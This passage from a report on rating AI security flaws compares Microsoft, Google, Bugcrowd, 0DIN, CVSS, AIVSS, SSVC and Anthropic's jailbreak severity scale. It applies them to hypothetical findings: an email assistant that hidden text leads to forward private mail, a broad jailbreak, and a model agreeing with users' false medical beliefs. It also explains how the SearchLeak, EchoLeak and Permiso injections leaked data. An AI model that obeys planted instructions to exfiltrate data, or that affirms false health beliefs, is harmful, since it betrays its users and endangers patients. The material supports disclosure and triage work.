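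SearchLeak, a flaw discovered by the security firm Varonis, required the victim to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The link contained a request that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The browser began to load the image before Microsoft's safeguard could disable it, and the stolen text reached the attacker through Bing. The attacker could have obtained login codes and password-reset links that were still valid. The scale suggests a rating of Important, but Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw Critical.

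There are other exceptions besides SearchLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists another Copilot leak that Microsoft rated Critical even though it requires user action. Microsoft (2026) gave the same rating to a Copilot flaw that also requires user action and lets an attacker tamper with data but exposes none. A fourth flaw, in Copilot's email summaries, received only an Important rating, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), although it had the highest score of the four on the numerical CVSS scale.

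So Microsoft rated three of these four flaws higher than its table suggests, perhaps because it considered them unusually easy to exploit. The advisories may also be an unrepresentative sample. Microsoft published the ones for SearchLeak and the tampering flaw only for transparency, after repairing both flaws on its own servers, and it may not publish advisories for milder flaws that it repairs this way.

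If finding A needed one click, the group could still suggest Critical and cite SearchLeak as a precedent. The rating might not affect the repair much, because Microsoft promises to prioritize both Important and Critical problems in its online services.

### Google's rewards as a severity scale

Google's AI bounty sets a maximum payment for each category of flaw, and these amounts can be read as a rough severity scale. The highest maximum is for "rogue actions", in which an attack changes a victim's account or data or makes a product do something harmful. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats one of Google's examples, a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door. Leaks of sensitive data rank second, with a maximum of $15,000 in the most important products, compared with $20,000 for rogue actions. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward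 Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* puts the limit for lesser problems, such as help with phishing or the theft of a model, at $5,000.

The amount also depends on the product tier, so a leak from a minor product earns less even if the victim loses the same information. The tier presumably reflects how many people are at risk and how much they entrust to the product. The categories don't rank the same way in every tier. In the middle tier, SecurityWeek gives a maximum of $15,000 for both actions and leaks.

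Google and Microsoft differ most over stolen models. Microsoft rates the copying of a confidential model as Critical, the same rating it gives to stealing a user's mail without the user clicking anything. Google would pay at most a third as much for a stolen model as for leaked mail. The victim of model theft is the company, so Google's ranking is closer to a rating by harm to users.

The price paid for a flaw depends on more than its severity. Google pays bonuses for novelty and for well-written reports, neither of which makes a flaw more harmful. It may also pay more for the kinds of flaw it most wants outsiders to look for.

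One panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available under Google's abuse and security categories, so the group should describe every consequence it has confirmed. If the hidden text in finding A also created a rule forwarding all future mail, it would have changed the victim's account, and the finding might qualify as a rogue action.

### Ratings on bounty platforms

The bounty platform Bugcrowd starts from the type of attack instead. Its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* (2025) assigns each type a baseline priority from P1, the most urgent, to P5. Prompt injection is P1, the same as an attack that lets an outsider run code on a company's server. "Excessive agency", which means an AI system has more power to act than it should, is P2.

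Finding A fits both descriptions because the assistant obeys hidden text and can send mail without asking. Its baseline could be P1 or P2, depending on which name the group puts on the form, but the victim loses the same mail either way.

Bugcrowd's ratings for ordinary web flaws depend more on the consequences. When an outsider can reach other people's records by changing a number in a web address, the baseline is P1 for both viewing and modifying sensitive information, P2 for only modifying it and P3 for only viewing it. A flaw that exposed an online shop's customer invoices in this way would start at P3, while a prompt injection that only made a chatbot answer in rhyme would start at P1, two levels higher. These are only baselines, so the company running the bounty would presumably lower the rating for the prompt injection.

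0DIN rates "content manipulation" as High, whereas Microsoft assigns no severity level to altered output. But besides false summaries, 0DIN's category includes corrupted training data and output that contains malicious scripts, which could justify the rating.

The platform Intigriti scores security findings with CVSS but works out a separate severity table with each customer for safety findings, according to *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026). Severity depends on the type of harm, who is affected, how exposed the output is and what the customer fears most. For example, hateful language in an advertisement for a children's book would rate much higher than the same words on an internal page. Barlow also argues that a crude jailbreak that produces something the customer cares about is worth more than an elegant one that doesn't.

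### Three versions of finding A

Small changes to finding A can move it from the top of Microsoft's scale to no rating. In the version the group tested, the user requests a summary of the inbox and the assistant forwards private mail without asking. In a second version, the assistant puts the private text into a link, and the text leaves the mailbox only if the user clicks the link. In a third, the hidden text only distorts the summary, for example by adding that a supplier has a new bank account.

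The table gives ratings for all three, along with findings B and C. The ratings in the Google column apply if findings A and C are in Gmail's assistant and finding B works on Gemini.

| Finding | Microsoft's scale | Google's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **A, no click** | Critical | Data leak, up to $15,000 |
| **A, one click** | Important, with precedents for Critical | Data leak, up to $15,000 |
| **A, distorted summary** | Content-related issue, no level | Probably nothing, unless the effect persists |
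| **B: jailbreak that works on many subjects** | No level | Nothing |
| **C: agreement with false medical beliefs** | No level | Nothing |

The first rating depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user action. EchoLeak suggests that it does not, because it became known as a zero-click attack even though, according to TechRepublic, it worked when Copilot retrieved the malicious email during normal use. The group's report should state exactly what the user does and point out that asking for a summary is the product's intended use.

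Finding A also closely resembles one of Google's examples, in which an injected prompt summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Accounts of Google's table mention no separate amounts for attacks with and without a click, so the first two versions have the same maximum, though the panel could still pay less for the second.

Google would probably pay for the third version only if its effect lasted. Google's phishing category requires an attacker to insert web code persistently into a Google-branded page that other users see. Another category, "context manipulation", covers lasting changes to an AI system's environment that need little action by the user, according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. Hidden text that made the assistant remember the false bank account in later conversations might qualify, but a single false summary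 would not.

A real case shows how the third version can turn into the second. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes emails with hidden text that made Copilot add a false security alert to its summary. The alert alone was altered output. But in some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and put them into a link in the alert. Clicking the link could have sent those messages to the attacker. Permiso notes that theft would depend on the user's permissions and the company's other protections.

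Permiso reported the email-summary flaw on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft rated it Important, and the advisory classifies it as information disclosure. A report that mentioned only the false alert might have gone no further than a content team.

Before the group reports a distorted summary, it should check in its own test accounts whether the summary can include a link that contains private text. It should also test every place where the assistant appears, because Permiso found that Copilot in Teams followed the hidden instructions more readily than Copilot in Outlook.

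### Why findings B and C barely register

Finding B has no rating because its direct effects stay in the attacker's own session. Google excluded jailbreaks partly for this reason. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* says Microsoft also rejected some Copilot reports partly for this reason.

Microsoft recognizes that jailbreaks can cause wider harm, and its 2024 post lists ransomware and usable instructions for crimes among the possible results. However, Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* argues that attacks through hidden text are riskier because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. This is a reasonable way to compare the risks to a company that uses an AI assistant, but like Google's argument about sessions, it leaves out victims who do not use the product.

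Most security scales exclude Finding C because it has no attacker. This exclusion goes back at least to the guide that Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote for Microsoft. The research behind the guide covered both deliberate attacks on machine learning and accidental failures, but the guide covered only the attacks. Red Hat likewise classes harmful output as a safety issue rather than a vulnerability.

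Finding C could still do more harm than finding A. If 100,000 people a month confidently told the assistant something false about their health, and it agreed with 60 per cent of them, as in the group's tests, it would agree with 60,000 people. If one in 1,000 of those people then made a dangerous decision that they would otherwise have avoided, 60 people a month would be in danger. An attacker who used finding A against a single law firm might steal mail from fewer people than that. Nobody knows the true figure for finding C, which is partly why it is hard to rate.

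### A defect or a division of labour

There is a good case for keeping findings like C off a security scale. A different team usually has to fix them, and security staff need ratings they can apply quickly and consistently. Security staff can check whether mail left an account, but to rate a piece of bad medical advice they would have to know who read it and what that person did next. If both findings were in one queue, someone would also have to compare harms as different as a leaked mailbox and a missed dose of insulin.

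This division only works if somebody handles the content issues. Microsoft has a separate process for them, but its promise to prioritize Important and Critical problems doesn't cover a finding with no severity level. Other companies may have no process for content issues at all. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16 per cent of vendors specify which AI issues they accept, 44 per cent don't mention AI, and 39 per cent either dismiss reports about AI or have no way to receive them.

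Treating the distorted summary as a matter for a different team is harder to defend. It has an attacker and a victim, and a company misled into paying an invoice into the wrong bank account may lose more than it would from a leaked email. Microsoft has itself found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants recommend their products, and warned that they could bias advice about health and finance without the user's knowledge. A scale that is supposed to depend on consequences should have a level for such attacks, at least when the false output leads someone to act.

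Finding B shows a different kind of omission in the two companies' scales. The harm to its victims depends on what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak, and neither scale measures that.

For finding C, a second scale like Intigriti's is probably best. Agreeing with a false belief about insulin could be rated moderate in a general chatbot and critical in an assistant for diabetes patients. But Barlow, who works for Intigriti, says its safety ratings reflect what a finding would have cost the customer, the company running the bounty. That company may lose nothing if a patient follows bad advice and never complains. The group's report on finding C should therefore describe the harm to patients separately, including who is likely to hold the false belief and what could happen if they act on it.

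## Numerical scores for model vulnerabilities

Security teams often express severity as a number instead of a level such as Critical or Important. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. CVSS works acceptably for finding A, the email assistant that forwards private mail, but poorly for finding B, the jailbreak. 0DIN and OWASP, a software security non-profit, have each published a formula meant to suit AI better.

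### How CVSS works

The main part of CVSS is the base score, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit a vulnerability with how much damage the attacker can do. Version 4.0 is the latest, but version 3.1 was still the most widely used when Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, compared several scoring systems. Its arithmetic is also simple enough to do by hand. It has eight inputs:

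| Input | Possible values | Finding A |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack vector:** where the attacker must be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| **Attack complexity:** how hard the attack is | Low, High | Low |
| **Privileges required:** what access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None |
| **User interaction:** whether anyone besides the attacker must act | None, Required | None |
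| **Scope:** whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged, Changed | Unchanged |
| **Confidentiality:** how much private data leaks | None, Low, High | High |
| **Integrity:** how much the attacker can tamper with | None, Low, High | None |
| **Availability:** how much stops working | None, Low, High | None |

Each value except the scope has a fixed weight. For finding A, the weights of the first four inputs are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and high confidentiality damage has a weight of 0.56. When the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

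Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)) = 3.60

The sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and anything higher is Critical, so Finding A is High.

The score's decimal place suggests more precision than the inputs have. Someone could argue that asking for a summary of the inbox counts as user interaction, or that an attack with a 30 per cent failure rate is complex. The scope is also debatable, because the assistant and the mailbox might be one system or two. The table shows how much these answers affect the score, even when everyone agrees about what happened in the tests.

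| Interpretation of finding A | CVSS 3.1 score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant and the mailbox are separate systems, so the scope changes | 8.6 | High |
| The inputs listed above | 7.5 | High |
| Asking for a summary counts as user interaction | 6.5 | Medium |
| The failures make the attack complex | 5.9 | Medium |
| The request counts as interaction and the attack is complex | 5.3 | Medium |

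Version 4.0 resolves some of this. It divides user interaction into passive and active, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, and asking for a summary presumably counts as passive. It also replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems.

CVSS scores can fail to reflect differences that matter to an AI company's customers. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language model systems, notes that the threat from a malicious insider gets the same severity whether a company runs a model on its own computers or on someone else's.

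### Inputs with no clear value for a jailbreak

For finding B, the attacker can be anywhere, needs at most an ordinary account and doesn't need help from another user, so those inputs are fairly easy to set. The complexity rating is less certain, because CVSS has no input for a success rate.

The larger problem is how CVSS measures damage. Suppose finding B makes a chatbot write ransomware. No private data has leaked, nobody has altered a file on the company's servers, and the chatbot still works. If the analyst therefore enters None for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the CVSS score is 0.

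Another analyst might regard the forbidden answer as a loss of integrity, since the attacker has made the system do something its makers meant to prevent. Rating the integrity damage as low gives a score of 5.3, and rating it as high gives 7.5. The analysts could therefore agree about the ransomware and still give scores of 0, 5.3 and 7.5. Version 4.0's rating for damage to other systems is little help, because the ransomware's victims may have no connection with the chatbot.

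Finding C, the agreement with false medical beliefs, fits even less well. It has no attacker, so questions about the attacker's location and required access have no sensible answer.

CVSS is more useful when a model is part of a larger system that someone can break into. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) modelled attacks on a medical assistant and used the CVSS records of similar vulnerabilities to estimate how easy each attack would be. For the prompt injections, it could use two existing entries in the CVE catalogue, one for instructions typed directly into a model and one for hidden instructions.

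### Four scoring systems and 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether older scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They selected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and attacks that corrupt a model's training. They scored each attack with CVSS 3.1 and three other systems:

- **DREAD**, which Microsoft originally developed, is the average of five marks out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery.
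- **OWASP Risk Rating** combines marks for likelihood, such as the attacker's skill and motivation, with marks for impact, such as lost data and harm to a company's reputation.
- **SSVC** (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree. For a supplier, the answers to a few questions lead to one of four decisions: defer the repair, schedule it, make it ahead of schedule or make it immediately.

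Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, did the scoring. The researchers averaged the results for each input and checked the reasoning themselves. They then measured how much each input varied within each type of attack, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numerical marks. In DREAD, the marks for damage varied by less than 10 per cent in five of the seven types and were mostly 7, 8 or 9. Marks for reproducibility varied more. For "white-box" jailbreaks, which require access to a model's internals, they ranged from 6 to 9, a variation of about 18 per cent.

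The CVSS inputs also did little to distinguish the attacks. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and only attack complexity separated attacks of the same type reasonably well. For 53 attacks, the answer to SSVC's question about exploitation was that a working demonstration existed. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks. They recommended new scores that include success rates, the kind of model under attack and harms such as misinformation.

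Two prompt injections illustrate their complaint. One used hidden instructions, much like finding A, and the other tampered with the record of a chat. Both received the same values for all eight CVSS inputs, and so the same score of 5.9, but SSVC put the hidden instructions in its most urgent category and the tampering in its least urgent.

The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker than it looks. The final CVSS scores varied more than the separate inputs did. For the 40 attacks in five of the types (both kinds of jailbreak, prompt injection, evasion and corrupted training), the scores ranged from 5.3 to 9.3, with 15 rated Medium, 23 High and 2 Critical. Similar scores within a type may also mean that the attacks are about equally severe. Showing that the scores miss real differences would require comparing them with an independent measure of harm, such as the losses from actual attacks.

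The use of AI raters is another weakness. GPT-4o first gave two jailbreaks identical marks under OWASP's system, then changed several of them when the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, so the request caused some of the variation. In the results, four white-box jailbreaks have the same eight CVSS inputs, but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1, which is impossible under a fixed formula.

The researchers checked their method on nine older software vulnerabilities that people had already scored. The AI systems' CVSS inputs matched the human ones exactly in seven cases, but their SSVC answers matched in only one. Even the CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, because they could have seen the published scores during training. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examined AI ratings of real bug bounty reports, using a test set of 240 whose CVSS inputs companies had validated. The models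 tended to err in particular directions, and averaging three models doesn't remove an error that all three make.

The study's most useful result is how inconsistently its AI raters scored the damage from jailbreaks. For eight "black-box" jailbreaks, which an ordinary user could attempt, they rated the damage to integrity High for three, Low for two and None for three. They rated the damage to confidentiality Low for all eight under CVSS, but 7 to 9 out of 10 under OWASP's system. The inconsistency probably comes partly from CVSS itself, which has no settled answers to the questions human analysts would also face about finding B.

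### AIVSS, a score for agents

An AI agent can turn a small weakness into a larger one because it acts on what it reads. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored flaws in "skills", add-on packages that give agents new abilities. Under CVSS 4.0, prompt injections averaged 3.57 and flaws that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the Low range. An AI judge still marked the data flaws as suspicious because an agent could follow a skill's written instructions and send the data elsewhere.

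OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. The current version is 0.8, which OWASP released in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

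The assessor gives each of ten agent factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. They are the agent's:

- freedom to act without human approval
- access to tools
- reliance on ordinary language for instructions
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictability
- opacity, meaning how hard it is to trace its decisions
- memory
- ability to change identity or permissions
- connections to other agents
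- ability to modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if the system has weak defences or none, 0.83 if it has partial defences and 0.67 if it has strong, tested ones.

In one of OWASP's ten scored examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The agent factors add up to 6.5, and the threat multiplier is 0.97:

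Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

The rating rises from Low to High mostly because of the agent, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example with a shorter memory or more human oversight, before trying to repair the underlying flaw.

The example also contains a questionable CVSS input. OWASP records active user interaction because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but user interaction means action by someone other than the attacker. Llama made the same mistake in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study, and they corrected it. Correcting it here would raise the CVSS score that the calculation starts from.

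Suppose finding A has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.0. The assistant acts without approval (1), responds to ordinary language (1) and is unpredictable (1). Its tools, use of surrounding information, opacity and memory are limited (0.5 each), and the other three factors are absent (0). The factors add up to 5, so the uplift is 3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.5, and the AIVSS score is 8.5.

If the company makes the assistant ask before it forwards anything, the factor for acting without approval falls to 0, but the score falls only to 8.2. If the assessor also counts the confirmation as a strong, tested defence, the score drops to 5.5. One repair can therefore change two factors, and the mitigation factor affects the score much more than the factor that describes the repair most directly. OWASP calls the mitigation factor's minimum of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well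 their defences work.

AIVSS also narrows the differences between scores. Suppose the agent factors for two flaws both add up to 8, and a demonstration exists for each. If their CVSS scores are 3.0 and 8.0, their AIVSS scores are 8.4 and 9.6, so a difference of 5 points shrinks to about 1. In OWASP's ten examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover every level from Low to Critical. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate major risks, so high scores are not surprising, but a company with ten flaws in one powerful agent could find nearly all of them rated as urgent.

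OWASP warns against reading too much into the decimals. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 should have the same priority because both are Critical, and averages of several scores are meaningless. OWASP still treats 6.8 and 7.2 as different because they are on opposite sides of a severity boundary, although the gap is about as small.

AIVSS suits finding A better than finding B. It accounts for what an agent can do but still relies on CVSS to rate the damage, so it doesn't help an analyst decide whether a jailbreak harms integrity.

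### 0DIN's formula for jailbreaks

0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework leaves out confidentiality, integrity and availability altogether. It measures how widely a jailbreak works and how good the forbidden answers are. 0DIN uses it to triage hundreds of submissions a month and prints the score on every flaw it discloses, according to Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*. The 0DIN formula is:

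Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × output quality)

Each term is a fraction between 0 and 1. For instance, Vendors is the number of AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, divided by the number tested. Quality is an average from 0DIN's own tests. In the copyright test, the score depends on how much of the answer matches the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book.

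Suppose finding B works on models from 3 of 5 vendors, on 7 of 10 models and on 2 of 3 subjects, with an output quality of 0.8. The vendors term contributes 10 × 0.25 × 3/5, or 1.5 points. With the other three terms worked out in the same way, the score is:

1.5 (vendors) + 1.05 (models) + 2 (subjects) + 2.4 (output quality) = 6.95

The next table compares this result with some variations.

| Jailbreak | Vendors | Models | Subjects | Quality | Score |
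|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding B** | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | 6.95 |
| **Finding B, with 31 models as the denominator** | 3 of 5 | 7 of 31 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| **Narrow flaw with perfect output** | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.65 |
| **Works everywhere, with output of modest quality** | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 0.7 | 9.1 |

The second row is the same jailbreak with the same seven successes. An earlier 0DIN description of the formula capped the number of models at 10. The newer one caps it at 31, although its worked example still uses 10. The number of subjects can change too, and if finding B worked on 2 of 5 subjects instead of 2 of 3, its score with 31 models would fall to 5.4. A score of 6.95 therefore means little unless the group also states how many vendors, models and subjects it tested.

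The formula heavily rewards breadth, as the narrow flaw shows. Vendors, models and subjects together make up 70 per cent of the weight, so a jailbreak that gives flawless answers about one subject on one model cannot score above 3.65 here. That would be Low on the CVSS scale, even if the subject were a nerve agent and the model ran the world's most popular chatbot. The formula has no term for the number of people who use a model.

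It also has no term for how dangerous a subject is. A jailbreak that extracts a children's book and a drug recipe gets the same credit for the subjects it covers as one that extracts instructions for two biological weapons. The quality term doesn't correct this, because it measures how complete an answer is within its subject, so a perfect copy of a book chapter gets full marks.

Quality also affects the scores of accepted jailbreaks less than its weight suggests. 0DIN's tests require at least 70 per cent for dangerous substances and 80 per cent for copyrighted text. If every answer in the average passes, quality is between 0.7 and 1.0, so it can change the score by at most 0.9 points. Extending finding B from 3 vendors to 5 would add a full point.

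These weights make sense for a buyer like 0DIN, because a technique that works on many companies' models probably exploits something the models have in common. Counting the affected models is also easier than measuring harm. But a company deciding how quickly to repair its own model needs to know what an attacker can do with the model's answers, and has little reason to care how many competitors have the same problem.

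The formula also omits the success rate, although the earlier description required jailbreaks to be consistently reproducible. That description also excluded role-play jailbreaks because they have endless variations. If finding B depends on a fictional scene, the group should ask 0DIN whether it qualifies before calculating a score.

### Severity and the likelihood of attack

Even a perfect severity score would not show which flaws attackers are likely to use. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Attackers may ignore a flaw that could do enormous damage because it is too awkward to exploit, and use a milder one every day.

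Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research that found choosing vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. An alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, a company using EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work a CVSS-based strategy takes. But EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected system is to the company, and it covers only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, which most jailbreaks lack.

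The US government has moved towards decision trees. In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to set repair deadlines by four questions instead of a severity score:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the vulnerability on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

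CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers. If a flaw gives an attacker total control but is not on the list, not exposed and not automatable, the agency can wait until the next major upgrade to fix it. The agency must fix the same flaw within three days if it is on a public system and the attack can be automated. If attackers have already exploited the flaw, the agency must also investigate whether they got in.

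The directive is about installing fixes and does not apply to AI companies repairing their own models, but it is still useful for thinking about finding A. In this table, "exposed" means that anyone on the internet can email the assistant.

| Version of finding A | Known exploitation | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As the group tested it** | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
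| **Criminals already use it** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| **Each email has to be written by hand for its victim** | No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| **The assistant reads only mail from colleagues** | No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| **It gives the attacker the whole system** | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |

The stolen mail is the same in the first four rows, but the deadline ranges from 3 to 60 days. A CVSS base score would not reflect the difference between the first two rows. The tree partly accounts for probability, because it counts a sufficiently small chance of total control as partial control.

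Decision trees also have problems. Someone has to answer the questions, and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports that only 45.8 per cent of CVE entries have the SSVC information that agencies need. The question about known exploitation would be misleading for finding B. CISA's list identifies vulnerabilities by CVE number, so a jailbreak without one cannot be on it, even if many criminals use it.

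A decision tree can also fail to separate flaws as badly as a score does. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study, SSVC assigned immediate repair to 32 of the 40 attacks in five of the types, which doesn't help a company choose if it can repair only ten of them this month. The tree's questions have to separate the flaws that a particular team receives. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents, intended for use alongside AIVSS.

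### The case for a common number

The reply to these objections is that a severity score still helps people communicate, even if it should not decide what they do. A researcher, a company and a customer can all read the same CVSS score without first learning one another's rating systems. Resilient Cyber accepts most of the criticism of CVSS but considers it worse for jailbreaks if every developer and regulator invents its own scale and everyone else has to translate between them. It prefers building on an existing effort such as AIVSS, though its author is a founding member of AIVSS.

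FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification from the non-profit organization that maintains CVSS, also lets companies add some of the missing information. A base score uses worst-case assumptions about the threat and the place where the software runs, and a company can adjust it when it knows more. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends doing so. Much of the objection therefore applies to companies that use only the base score. But this is only a partial defence of CVSS, because many companies ignore the option to adjust scores, and adjusting them requires information about attacks that hardly anyone publishes for language models.

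The case for using scores to communicate severity is strongest when people agree on what the inputs mean. A CVSS score for finding A is useful if the report lists the eight inputs and explains the debatable ones. The group could write "7.5, or 6.5 if asking for a summary counts as user interaction". The analyst can then correct one input without rejecting the whole rating.

For finding B, a CVSS score alone would hide the disagreement about what a jailbreak damages. The group would do better to report the 0DIN score with the counts behind it, the success rate per attempt, and the jailbreak's most harmful output. The group should also include its comparison with weaker models, because none of these formulas measures capability gain, a central part of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic and other companies are developing.

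## Rating a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker

If criminals can already get good ransomware elsewhere, a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write it adds little danger. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) therefore starts with capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. The scale covers only hacking, so the group could use it for the hacking part of finding B but not for findings A and C.

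Anthropic published the CJS scale as an early draft in July 2026 and asked for criticism. It had just restored access to Claude Fable 5, which it had suspended in June because of US export controls. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to draft the scale, according to Resilient Cyber. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks of users getting past a model's restrictions.

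Developers cannot expect to eliminate jailbreaks, so they have to rate them to decide which ones need an urgent response. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt.

### The four axes

CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, describe what the attacker gets, and the other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how soon the jailbreak could lead to real attacks.

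| Axis | Question | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) | Existing tools already do the same (0) |
| **Breadth** | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | Many | A single vulnerability (0) |
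| **Ease of weaponization** | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | One prompt, on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries (low) |
| **Discoverability** | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) |

The existing tools include vulnerability scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail) and public collections of exploits. They also include weaker AI models, according to Anthropic's 30 June announcement, as quoted by Resilient Cyber.

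The quality of the output also affects the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities in a program and only two are real. Only an expert could find those two by checking all 50. The attacker still has to supply much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace, so the score is lower.

Capability gain depends on skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on skill at using language models. A jailbreak that needs an expert in prompting to steer every conversation, but then produces exploits that impress professional hackers, would score high for capability gain and low for ease. A one-line trick that produces a beginner's network scan would score the other way round.

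A technique that makes a model exploit only one bug in one mail server scores zero for breadth. It would score much higher if it also worked on other programs and other kinds of bug. Anthropic points out that a broad technique is more likely to work for every step of a long attack, such as breaking into one computer, gaining an administrator's rights and moving to the rest of the network.

Discoverability depends partly on whether the person who found the jailbreak publishes it. If the group keeps finding B private, the technique could score zero for discoverability, but it would get the maximum score once the group published it. Even while the finding is private, zero may be too low, because another tester may find the same jailbreak independently.

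### From four scores to one level

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but does not specify the multiple. If the multiple were four, a Critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a Low one (4 × 4 × 4), so a company that averaged the levels of its jailbreaks would badly underestimate the worst ones.

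Because the scores are added, a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. A well-known jailbreak that is easy to use but helps attackers only slightly can get the same total as an obscure one that helps them a lot.

As an exception, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and the finding is rated Informational. The other three axes measure how widely and quickly attackers can use a new capability, so they are irrelevant when there isn't one. Without this rule, a jailbreak that only wrote simple network scans could get a high total because it was public, easy to use and worked on every network. A similar weakness let the harmless system prompt trick outrank the file-deleting assistant in the weighted ranking of the group's findings.

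The rule makes the difference between zero and one on capability gain more important than any other step. A jailbreak with full marks on the other axes is rated Informational if it scores zero on capability gain, but keeps all its points if it scores one. Researchers and companies will probably disagree about this step most often.

An assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

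- **One output is severe enough to need a response by itself.** The model might reveal an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, even though the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.
- **The developer has no fix in the near term,** because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- **The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another open finding.**

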